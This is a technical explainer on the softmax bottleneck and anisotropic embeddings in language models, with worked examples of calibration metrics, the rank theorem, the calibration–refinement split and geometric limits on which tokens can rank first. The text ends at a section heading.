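# The softmax bottleneck, anisotropic embeddings and the calibration of language models

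## How a language model produces probabilities, and what calibration requires

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Two features of language models have led some researchers to doubt that they can represent uncertainty well. One is the softmax bottleneck, a limit on the distributions a model can express when it computes the probabilities of a hundred thousand or more tokens from only a few thousand numbers. The other is anisotropy, the tendency of the vectors inside a model to point in similar directions.

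### From context to probabilities

Suppose the context is "She poured the tea into a". The model splits it into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At the last position, the stack outputs a hidden vector h of d numbers, which is the only information about the context that the final step receives. That step multiplies h by the output matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. Each row is its token's output embedding, and the dot product of that row with h is the token's score, or logit. The full list of logits is therefore z = Wh. Papers also call W the unembedding matrix or the LM head. Many models reuse their input embeddings as the rows of W, which the textbook chapter *Transformers* calls weight tying.

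Softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. In a toy model with d = 2, V = 3 and h = (2, 1), the numbers might come out like this:

| Token | Output embedding | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.665 |
| mug | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.245 |
| bowl | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.090 |

The sum is e² + e¹ + e⁰ ≈ 11.11, so "cup" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11 ≈ 0.67. To write text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again.

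The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this property in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*. They subtract the same vector from every row of W, which changes no prediction, and choose the vector so that W loses less accuracy when stored with fewer bits.

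In real models V is far larger than d. According to the configurations that Kadav and colleagues list, Qwen3.5-4B has a vocabulary of 248,320 and a hidden width of 2,560, a ratio of 97 to 1. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 has 129,280 tokens and a width of 7,168, or 18 to 1. Llama 3.1 405B has about 128,000 tokens and a width of 16,384, or roughly 8 to 1. Widening h adds many parameters, because W alone holds V × d numbers. In Qwen3.5-4B, W has 636 million, about 16% of the model's nominal size. Because W has only d columns, the matrix of logits for all contexts has rank at most d, which causes the softmax bottleneck.

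### Entropy, loss and training

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −ln p, with each token weighted by its probability p. The exponential of the entropy is the effective support size, which equals k when k tokens are equally likely. In the tea example, the entropy is 0.83 and the effective support size is 2.3, so the distribution is about as spread out as an even split among slightly more than two tokens.

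Suppose writers in this context actually continue with "cup" 50% of the time, "mug" 30% and "bowl" 20%. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the model's probability for each word, weighted by these true frequencies. Here it is 1.108. The lowest value any model could reach is 1.030, the entropy of the true distribution. The difference of 0.078 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the true distribution, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

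Training uses the same quantity, one token at a time. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define the loss at each position in *Speech and Language Processing* as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next. If the next word was "mug", the loss is −ln 0.245, or about 1.41. Only the true conditional distribution minimises the expected loss, a standard result that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) restate in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The target of training is therefore stricter than calibration, though a finite model trained on finite data will miss it.

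A model trained only in this way, on very large amounts of text, is called a base model. In post-training, developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and afterwards on preferences, so that it produces responses people rate higher. Preference training no longer rewards the model for matching the frequencies of text, which gives some reason to expect its probabilities to shift.

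Anyone running a model can also change its probabilities without retraining it by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. The tokens stay ranked in the same order of probability. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "cup" rises from 0.665 to 0.867, and at temperature 2 it falls to 0.51.

### Three standards of calibration

The weakest standard is pooled calibration, under which events that a model gives a 30% probability should happen about 30% of the time across all contexts. Most of the machine-learning literature applies this standard only to the class a model ranks first. Guo and colleagues give the example of a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. Predictions can also be pooled separately for each class, for example to test whether the word "mug" follows in 5% of the contexts where the model gave it a 5% probability.

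Strong calibration looks at the whole list of probabilities. Among all the contexts where the model produced exactly the distribution (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the three tokens should follow in just those proportions. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, write the condition as P(Y | g(X)) = g(X), where g(X) is the predicted distribution for input X and Y the outcome. They also give a small example of a classifier that passes every pooled test and fails this one. It makes six predictions about three classes, each equally often. Every row below is one prediction, and each arrow leads from the predicted probability of a class to its actual frequency:

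| Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.3 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 0.6 |
| 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| 0.6 → 0.7 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| 0.6 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 0.1 → 0.1 |

The classifier always assigns its top class a probability of 0.6, and across the six rows that class is correct 60% of the time. Class A receives 0.1 in the top two rows. It occurs 20% of the time in one and never in the other, which averages to 10%. The other pooled comparisons also match, but no row is correct as a whole. Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out that with many classes there is rarely enough data to check every row. A language model has a hundred thousand classes or more, so strong calibration over a full vocabulary is mostly a theoretical standard.

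Even strong calibration is a much weaker condition than exact agreement, which requires the predicted distribution to equal the true one in every context. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, illustrate the difference with coins. A predictor may give heads 50% because the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell apart two coins with opposite biases. In the second case, it is calibrated over the pair but wrong about each coin. In the extreme case, a language model that ignored its context and always output the overall frequencies of tokens in English would be strongly calibrated. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) makes the same observation about classifiers, where one that ignores its input and always outputs the overall class frequencies is no more accurate than chance.

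Even a calibrated classifier with good accuracy can give wrong probabilities. For example, a yes-or-no classifier might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 on two equally common kinds of question, where the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. It is calibrated and always picks the likelier answer, but its probability is wrong every time. *Beyond calibration* (2022) presents a classifier of this sort and says that people commonly mistake calibrated scores for true probabilities.

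It is hard to measure how far a model's probabilities are from the true distribution, because a corpus usually contains only one continuation of a given long context, and a distribution can't be estimated well from one outcome. Johnson and colleagues propose collecting two independent responses to each question, which ordinary training text does not provide, and training a model to predict the pair. If seeing one response helps a calibrated model predict the other, the model did not have the true distribution to begin with.

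What this report calls exact agreement is close to what *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calls "calibration in the strong sense". In that paper, from medical statistics, the term means correct probabilities at every combination of predictor values, which the paper describes as unachievable in practice.

### Scoring ten answers

The usual measure of pooled calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. In symbols, ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, where nₘ is the number of predictions in group m and n the total. Here are ten made-up answers in groups 0.2 wide, leaving out the empty groups:

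| Group | Confidence and result of each answer | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.95 right, 0.95 right, 0.90 right, 0.90 wrong | 0.925 | 0.750 | 0.175 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.70 right, 0.70 right, 0.70 wrong | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.033 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.30 right, 0.30 wrong, 0.30 wrong | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.033 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.175 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.3 × 0.033 = 0.09, but this figure depends on how the answers are grouped. Putting all ten in one group lowers it to 0.07, because the overconfidence in the top group partly cancels the underconfidence in the bottom group. Separating the 0.95s from the 0.90s raises it to 0.11. Small differences in ECE between two models therefore deserve little weight, especially when they come from studies that group answers differently.

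The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and the answers don't need to be grouped. For the ten answers, the score is about 0.22. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) notes that the score combines calibration error with sharpness, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score above zero.

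AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. The table has six right answers and four wrong ones, which make 24 pairs. Counting ties as half, the right answer has higher confidence in 17.5 of them, so AUROC is about 0.73. Halving every confidence would make calibration much worse but would not change AUROC.

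ECE can also improve while the Brier score and AUROC get worse. Replacing all ten confidences with 0.6, the overall accuracy, lowers ECE to zero but raises the Brier score to 0.24 and lowers AUROC to 0.5. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) ran the same comparison as a simulation with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. A constant confidence of 0.5 got an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. They also tried an estimator that reported only how easy each question was. It did well on every measure, with an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same confidence.

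### Where uncertainty appears

All these measures take a probability as given, but a language model can provide more than one kind. Token probabilities, the direct output of softmax, reflect uncertainty about both facts and wording. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might respond "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The first token can be quite uncertain even when the likely responses all give the same answer.

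The answer probability is the total probability of all replies that give the same answer, however they are worded. In principle, one computes it by multiplying the token probabilities along each possible reply and adding the results for replies that mean the same. There are far too many replies to list, so Nakkiran and colleagues sample several at temperature 1, have another language model reduce each to a short answer, and count how often each answer appears. If 14 replies out of 20 amount to "Paris", its answer probability is about 0.7. In a multiple-choice test, the letter is the whole answer, so the token probability and the answer probability are the same.

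Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, distinguish a model's confidence in one answer, which is the probability it gives that answer, from its uncertainty over all possible answers. A model that gives Paris 0.5 and Lyon 0.5 is as confident in Paris as one that gives Paris 0.5 and spreads the rest over fifty towns, but its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is much lower.

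Stated confidence is what a model writes about its own answer, such as "I am 70% sure". Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write such statements. They also used a method partway between stated confidence and token probability, in which they appended "True/false:" to an answer the model had already given and took the probability of the token "True" as its confidence in that answer. Stated and sampled probabilities can differ. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads. The models correctly report 0.7 when asked, but do not assign heads that probability when they simulate a toss.

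The output matrix acts directly only on token probabilities. Its errors carry over to answer probabilities, where they may cancel over many wordings or build up over a long reply. To state its confidence as "70%", a model needs high logits on just a few tokens, and the rest of the distribution hardly matters. Whether 70 is the right number depends mostly on what the earlier layers compute. The claim that the last layer, or the geometry of the embeddings, limits how well a model represents uncertainty therefore needs separate evidence for token probabilities, answer probabilities and stated confidence. In each case, the evidence must show that the limit damages calibration, not only exact agreement with the true distribution.

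## The 2018 rank theorem, and why a wrong distribution can still be calibrated

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) proved in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that a language model whose hidden vector has too few dimensions must predict the wrong distribution in at least one context. The paper appeared at a conference in 2018 and gave the softmax bottleneck its name. Its theorem shows only that such a model cannot match the true distribution exactly in every context. It does not establish how wrong the model must be, whether English meets the theorem's condition, or whether the error harms calibration.

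### Rank, in a language with three contexts

The table describes a made-up language with only three contexts and three tokens, "left", "straight" and "right". For each context, it gives the true probabilities of the tokens, in that order, and their natural logarithms. The last column shows the logarithms after adding a constant to each row, which makes the pattern easier to see.

| Context | Probabilities | Logarithms | Shifted logarithms |
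|---|---|---|---|
| Her hotel was probably on the right, so she went | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | −2.41, −1.41, −0.41 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Her hotel was probably on the left, so she went | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | −0.41, −1.41, −2.41 | 1, 0, −1 |
| At the T-junction she went | 0.4995, 0.001, 0.4995 | −0.69, −6.91, −0.69 | 0, −6.21, 0 |

Yang and colleagues put the true log-probabilities of a language in a matrix A, with a row for each context and a column for each token. In the toy language, A is the block of nine logarithms in the third column. For English, A would have V columns and a row for every context anyone might write.

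The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of basis rows that can be scaled and added to make every row of the matrix. In the last column, the second row is −1 times the first, so one basis row is enough for both. No multiple of (−1, 0, 1) gives (0, −6.21, 0), so making the T-junction's row takes a second basis row, and the shifted matrix has rank 2. A itself has rank 3, because undoing the shifts takes one more basis row, (1, 1, 1).

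### The proof

The model's logits also form a matrix, HWᵀ, where H has d columns and its rows are the hidden vectors h for all contexts. Each row of HWᵀ is a linear combination of the d columns of W, with the entries of h as coefficients, so the rank of HWᵀ is at most d. Adding layers or training data doesn't raise this limit, because the earlier layers only determine the coefficients.

A model is right in every context only if softmax always turns its logits into the true probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the correct logits for a context are its row of A plus any constant.

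The freedom to shift each row helps the model by at most one unit of rank. Every shifted row is the old row plus a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), so any set of rows that spans the old matrix also spans the shifted one once (1, 1, …, 1) is added to the set. Undoing the shifts also adds a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to each row, so by the same argument no choice of shifts can lower the rank by more than one.

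A model is right in every context only if HWᵀ equals some shifted version of A. Every shifted version has rank at least rank(A) − 1, and HWᵀ has rank at most d, so a model with d < rank(A) − 1 must get at least one context wrong. In the toy language, rank(A) − 1 is 2, so a model needs d of at least 2 to get every context right. Two dimensions are enough, because output embeddings of (−1, 0), (0, −6.21) and (1, 0), with hidden vectors of (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), reproduce the last column exactly.

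Yang and colleagues assume that every token has some chance of occurring in every context, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. They work with a finite list of contexts, but their result also applies to a language with infinitely many, because a model that fails on any finite list of a language's contexts fails on the language. They also prove a converse. If d is at least the lowest rank that shifting can reach, and the network can compute any function of the context, then some setting of its parameters gives the right distribution in every context.

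Kanai, Yamanaka and colleagues (2018) give a shorter proof of the theorem in *Sigsoftmax*. Softmax log-probabilities are the logits minus a single number, the logarithm of the denominator. They are therefore linear combinations of the d columns of W and the vector (1, 1, …, 1), and lie in a space of at most d + 1 dimensions. If a language's true log-probabilities span more than d + 1 dimensions, the model cannot produce them all. The "minus 1" in the theorem comes from the extra dimension added by the vector of ones.

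The theorem does not give the size of the error. Suppose the probabilities at the T-junction were 0.334, 0.332 and 0.334. A would still have rank 3, as it does with the probabilities in the table, so a model with d = 1 still could not match all three contexts. But it could match the two hotel contexts and give each direction 1/3 at the T-junction, which is only about 0.000004 nats from the truth in KL divergence (a nat is the unit of entropy and loss when the logarithms are natural). With the probabilities in the table, the same compromise is 0.398 nats from the truth, about a hundred thousand times as far.

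### Does natural language have high rank?

Yang and colleagues present high rank as a hypothesis, which they say is hard to prove because nobody has access to the true distribution of a language. One of their arguments is that next-token probabilities depend on context. For example, "korea" is likely to follow "north" in a news article on international politics but unlikely to in a textbook on US domestic history. They also point out that if the rank were low, a few hundred basic patterns, added and subtracted in different amounts, would generate every next-token distribution. They know of no natural concept in linguistics or cognitive science that corresponds to such patterns.

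Neither argument is strong. A single ingredient that makes "korea" more likely in political news could handle the "north" example, and patterns can exist without anyone having a name for them. The "few hundred" also reflects the models of 2017. Current hidden vectors have thousands of numbers, so the hypothesis would now have to be much stronger to have the same consequences.

Their experiments used a mixture of softmaxes, an output layer that averages several softmax distributions and so avoids the limit on rank. On the Penn Treebank, a small corpus with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the log-probabilities of an ordinary model with d = 400 had rank 400. In the mixture, raising the number of softmaxes from 3 to 15 raised the rank from 6,467 to 9,981 and lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, from 58.6 to 56.0. The mixture brought no gain in models trained to predict single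 characters, where V is only a few dozen and there is no bottleneck. This makes it more likely that the bottleneck was hurting the word-level models, but adding softmaxes also makes a model more flexible in ways other than rank. Also, 9,981 is the rank of the mixture's log-probabilities, and the rank for English itself could be different.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) estimated next-token probabilities without using a model, by counting which tokens followed each four-token context in three text collections. They then measured how well a lower-rank matrix could approximate these probabilities. A rank of one or two thousand halved the error, but the error became negligible only at ranks above 10,000 to 15,000.

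That does not establish high rank in the theorem's sense, because these are probabilities and the theorem is about their logarithms. The difference is large when counts are sparse. Suppose 10,000 contexts each occur once, and a different token follows each. The matrix of observed probabilities has a single 1 in every row, and its rank is 10,000. A softmax model with d = 2 can still approximate this matrix arbitrarily closely if its output embeddings are at different points on a circle and each context has a very long hidden vector that points towards the right token.

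*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting logits. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the Pile, a large public training corpus, and counted what followed each one. He then freely fitted a separate vector of 2,560 numbers for each context, with one output matrix shared by all of them. This shows how well a model could do if the softmax bottleneck were its only limitation. The fit came far closer to the counts than any of the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on the same corpus. Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis "does not hold", at least for this sample.

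The sample is small compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay good with more contexts. Many of the contexts were also easy to predict. The median entropy across contexts was 0.24, an effective support size of 1.3 tokens, and the circle example shows that nearly certain predictions need very little rank. But the mean entropy was 1.59, so the sample also included many uncertain contexts.

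Izzo also found that the Pythia models do poorly when the next token is truly uncertain. Among contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model's distribution was further from the counts when the counts had higher entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.81. One example is a code fragment ending in "private String", where a variable name comes next. The effective support size is about 310 tokens for the counts and about 1,000 for the model's distribution. The low-rank fit suggests that most of the models' error has some cause other than the softmax bottleneck, although people attribute this kind of failure to it.

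The true distribution of an artificial language is known. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) generated 2,100 languages from random automata, simple machines that move between at most 16 states and emit symbols with fixed probabilities. They trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers on text from these languages. Rank was the strongest predictor of KL divergence from the true distribution for the recurrent networks. It was also a significant predictor for the transformers, though the expected length of the strings mattered more. A wider hidden vector reduced the divergence, as did higher entropy in the language after controlling for the other factors, so randomness in itself did not make a language hard to learn. The study shows that high rank makes small languages harder to learn, but it does not establish the rank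 of English.

Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked beyond the next token. They built a matrix with a row for each "history", such as the opening of an encyclopedia article. Each column pairs a "future", meaning a piece of text that might come next, with one token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's logit after the model reads the history followed by the future. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, with 50 likely tokens for each future, and tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

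These matrices were close to low rank. The singular values of a matrix measure how much each of its rank-one components contributes, and here the i-th singular value fell roughly as i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 in most cases. For the largest model, OLMo-7b, α was 0.536. When α is above 1/2, any chosen relative accuracy needs only a fixed rank, however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 1/2 the rank needed for high accuracy grows in proportion to the matrix's size. A smaller OLMo model had an α of 0.374 before training, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

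The softmax bottleneck does not explain this result. Even a model with d = 1 can produce a different number for every pair of history and future, and a table of arbitrary numbers can have any rank. But an exponent so close to the threshold gives a weak guarantee. If the power law with α = 0.536 held exactly for a matrix of unlimited size, halving the error of a good approximation would require more than a hundred million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues also measured the KL divergence directly, over the 50 chosen tokens, and found that it fell steadily as they raised the rank from 5 to 500.

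These results don't establish the rank of English. For single tokens, a model with an ordinary output layer has logits of rank at most d whatever language it learned from, so low rank there isn't evidence about the language. For longer sequences, low rank is a real discovery, but it may come from the way networks learn. A model could learn the large regularities of English and smooth over thousands of small ones, which would give its logits lower rank than the language. A follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), accordingly defines logit rank as a property of a model.

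Exact rank may also be the wrong measure. Small irregularities can raise it, as the second version of the T-junction showed, and English must have many of them, so the condition d < rank(A) − 1 probably holds for every current model. The practical question is how much error this forces, and the evidence is fairly reassuring for wide models. Godey and colleagues trained output matrices of restricted rank on hidden vectors from several existing models, and performance suffered noticeably only below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size.

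### The T-junction with one number

A model can be well calibrated even when its distribution is badly wrong. Suppose a model with d = 1 has learned the output embeddings −1, 0 and 1 for "left", "straight" and "right". It matches the two hotel contexts exactly, with h = 1 and h = −1. At the T-junction, the true distribution is (1/2, 0, 1/2), with the probability of "straight" rounded down to zero.

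The hidden vector is now a single number, h. Raising h makes "right" more likely and "left" less likely, lowering it does the opposite, and no value makes both more likely than "straight". The expected loss is ln(e^(−h) + 1 + e^h), which is lowest at h = 0, where the model gives each direction a probability of 1/3. The loss is then ln 3, or 1.099 nats, while the entropy of the true distribution is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.405 nats is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's.

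On T-junctions alone, this model passes the pooled test, because at every junction it gives each of three events a probability of 1/3 and exactly one of them happens. Its top choice, with ties broken at random, is right a third of the time, so its ECE is zero. The model fails strong calibration, because the outcomes that follow the prediction (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) occur in the proportions (1/2, 0, 1/2). It also fails when predictions are pooled by token, because "straight" gets 1/3 every time and never happens.

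Now we add crossroads, where people go straight on two times in three, and left or right one time in six each. Left and right are again equally likely, so the best h is again 0 and the model again gives each direction 1/3. If crossroads are as common as T-junctions, this prediction is now correct on average. People go left half the time at T-junctions and a sixth of the time at crossroads, which averages to a third, and the same is true of right. They never go straight on at T-junctions but do so two thirds of the time at crossroads, which also averages to a third. The model is now strongly calibrated, although its output at the T-junction is unchanged and still 0.405 nats from the true distribution.

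### Calibration and refinement

The two results differ because the average loss has more than one part. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both proper scores, so reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score. Any proper score splits into a calibration error and a refinement error. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, trace the split to a 1963 paper by Sanders on the Brier score. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves a version for every proper score when forecasts come one after another. Older work calls the calibration part validity or reliability and the refinement part sharpness or resolution, according to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021).

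For cross-entropy the split works as follows. Let P be the true distribution in a context and Q the model's prediction. Group together all contexts that receive the same Q, and let C be the average of their true distributions. A model is strongly calibrated when C = Q for every group. The split is then

average loss = average of KL(C‖Q) + average entropy of C.

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the refinement error, the loss that would remain after replacing each prediction with the actual frequencies for its group. Part of that loss is the average entropy of P, which is unavoidable because the next token is uncertain. The rest is the grouping loss, the average of KL(P‖C), which arises because the model gives the same prediction in contexts where the true distributions differ.

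Subtracting the unavoidable part from both sides leaves

average KL(P‖Q) = average KL(C‖Q) + average KL(P‖C).

This follows from writing ln(P/Q) as ln(P/C) + ln(C/Q) and averaging over each group, where the average of P is C by definition. Here are the parts for the model that always answers 1/3, with three different mixes of junctions:

| Contexts | Unavoidable loss | Calibration error | Grouping loss |
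|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions only | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0 |
| Three T-junctions to each crossroads | 0.737 | 0.070 | 0.291 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.780 | 0 | 0.318 |

Each row adds up to 1.099. The output layer and the predictions are the same in every row, but as the mix of contexts changes, calibration accounts for less of the error and grouping for more.

Temperature scaling, a standard repair, would not detect the error in the top row. Berta and colleagues show that the calibration error equals the largest reduction in loss that any function of the model's predictions could achieve, and they estimate it with temperature scaling, which picks the temperature that gives the lowest loss. At the T-junction the logits are all zero, and dividing them by any temperature leaves them at zero, so the estimate would be zero even though the true calibration error is 0.405. Changing the temperature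 keeps the logits in the space that W allows, so it cannot produce a distribution that the bottleneck rules out.

The other extreme is a strongly calibrated model that ignores its context and always outputs the overall token frequencies. This is possible even with d = 1. If each token's output embedding is the logarithm of its frequency and h = 1 in every context, softmax returns those frequencies. All contexts then form one group, so the calibration error is zero. But the model is nearly useless, since it gives "cup" the same probability after "She poured the tea into a" as in a tax form. Its loss is the entropy of the overall frequencies, which is the highest loss a strongly calibrated model can have.

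A softmax model with no calibration error therefore exists for any language and any hidden width, so a narrow output layer cannot by itself make a model miscalibrated. Yang and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the average of KL(P‖Q) is above zero when d < rank(A) − 1 and every context has nonzero probability. That average is the sum of calibration error and grouping loss. The theorem does not determine how much each contributes, which depends on which contexts receive the same prediction and how common each of those contexts is.

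## When several tokens should share the probability

At the T-junction, the model with one hidden number could not give "left" and "right" half the probability each, because the embedding of "straight" lay midway between theirs. Real models have far more hidden numbers, but a word whose embedding lies between two others may cause the same problem. In *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, Chang and McCallum (2022) argued that this happens when a text could continue with either of two quite different words. The distribution over next words then has several peaks in embedding space, with unlikely words between the likely ones.

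### King, woman and the parallelogram

Their main example is a sentence about a jester who debates whether to bow first to the woman or to the king. It breaks off at "the jester decided on the", so "king" and "woman" should each get about half the probability. The obstacle is a well-known regularity of word embeddings. Contexts that favour "queen" over "king" tend to favour "woman" over "man" to a similar degree, so the difference between the first two embeddings comes out close to the difference between the other two. If the differences are exactly equal, the four embeddings form a parallelogram with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, and

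w(king) + w(woman) = w(queen) + w(man).

Taking the dot product of each side with h gives the same equation for the logits:

z(king) + z(woman) = z(queen) + z(man).

If "king" and "woman" both had higher logits than "queen" and "man", the left side would be larger than the right. So no hidden vector can give both higher logits than the other two, however wide the model is.

Under the same equation, the best compromise is to give each of the four words a probability of 25%. Softmax turns equal sums of logits into equal products of probabilities, so p(king) × p(woman) = p(queen) × p(man) = c. When the true distribution is split 50/50 between "king" and "woman", the expected loss is −½ ln c, which is lowest when c is largest. Two positive numbers with product c add up to at least 2√c, so the four probabilities add up to at least 4√c. Their total can't exceed 1, so c is at most 1/16, which it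 reaches only when all four are equal. The loss is then ln 4, or 1.386 nats, which is 0.693 nats above the entropy of the true distribution.

As at the junctions, the model can make this error and still be calibrated. The model's best prediction for a 50/50 split between "queen" and "man" is also 25% for each of the four words, so the model is strongly calibrated if both kinds of context are equally common.

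Real embeddings form only approximate parallelograms. If w(king) + w(woman) differs from w(queen) + w(man) by a small vector ε, the average logit of "king" and "woman" can exceed the average of the other two by half the dot product of h and ε. In Chang and McCallum's example, ε is shorter than 0.01 and h is no longer than 20, so this lead is at most 0.1. That raises the two words from 25% each to only 26%, whereas a lead of 3 would allow 48% each.

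They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small, which has d = 768. They put two words from each four-word analogy into template sentences, such as one about a person who has been to Paris and Germany that ends "I love one of the places more, which is". They then fine-tuned the model to predict the last word, keeping the output embeddings fixed, and tested it on word pairs that were not in the training set. For well-known capitals and their countries, perplexity on opposite corners was 3.30 with an ordinary softmax and 2.18 with a mixture of three softmaxes. On adjacent corners, which the geometry does not block, the gap was much smaller, at 2.42 against 2.26. But for family words, which include "king" and "queen", the mixture lowered perplexity by a similarly small amount on opposite corners (2.95 to 2.82) and adjacent ones (2.38 to 2.27).

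In the Paris example, the ordinary model gave Paris 89.3%, France 4.5% and Germany 3.3%. If the embeddings of Paris, France, Germany and Berlin formed an exact parallelogram, with Paris and Germany at opposite corners, p(Paris) × p(Germany) would equal p(France) × p(Berlin). Berlin ranked below Germany, so the first product was at least 19 times the second and the parallelogram was not exact. If Paris and Germany were equally likely to be correct, the prediction's expected loss was 1.76 nats. An exact parallelogram would have allowed a loss as low as 1.39 nats, so geometry alone can't explain the error. The model had failed to learn a better prediction that its output matrix permitted.

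Chang and McCallum also tested whether wider models avoid the problem. They measured how close groups of related words come to linear dependence, compared with random groups from the same model, and found no consistent improvement with size. By this measure, groups of similar words were closer to dependence in GPT-J-6B (d = 4,096) than in GPT-2 Small.

One of their experiments tested answers rather than single words. It used ProtoQA, a dataset of questions with many acceptable answers, such as what people usually do before leaving for work, and a record of how often people gave each one. They sampled 150 answers per question from GPT-2 Medium and compared them with the human answers. An output layer designed to remove the problem by using several hidden vectors at once improved the various scores by only 0 to 1.5 percentage points.

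### Tokens that can never rank first

A parallelogram of embeddings stops two tokens from sharing the highest probability. An embedding's position can also prevent its token from ever being more probable than all the others, as Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) showed in *Stolen Probability*. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In a plane, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around them. An embedding inside the hull of the others is a weighted average of some of them, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits and can't exceed the largest of these.

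A token's probability can never be above one half if, in every context, some other token is at least as probable. In the model with one hidden number, "straight" is such a token, and its probability is never above 1/3, even at crossroads.

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched published models for tokens that no hidden vector can rank first. For each token, they used a fast method to look for a hidden vector that ranks it first. If that failed, they used a slower method that either found one or proved that none exists. They restricted each component of the hidden vector to between −100 and 100, because real activations rarely fall outside this range.

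Grivas and colleagues found that every token could rank first in the seven language models they tested, which included BERT and GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had tokens that could never rank first, and all 13 came from one group of 32 models with d = 512. Most of these tokens were single characters or fragments of garbled text. Only two were stems of real words, including "erecti", which occurred mainly in misspellings and rare medical terms. Grivas and colleagues concluded that the effect on translation quality would be negligible.

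The width of the embeddings explains much of why tokens that can never be the most probable are rare. With 10,000 random embeddings, Grivas and colleagues would expect no such tokens once the dimension d exceeds about 30. In a space of many dimensions, nearly every point in a random cloud is at a corner of its convex hull.

Both kinds of blocking come from one geometric fact. Any four points in a plane, with no three on a line, either have one point inside the triangle formed by the others or form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. If one point is inside the triangle, its token can never rank first. If the diagonals cross, as in a parallelogram, the tokens at two opposite corners can't both outrank the other two. With d = 2, every set of four tokens therefore has one of these problems. Avoiding both requires more dimensions, and the number needed depends on how many tokens should rank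 above the rest together.

### How many tokens a matrix can put on top

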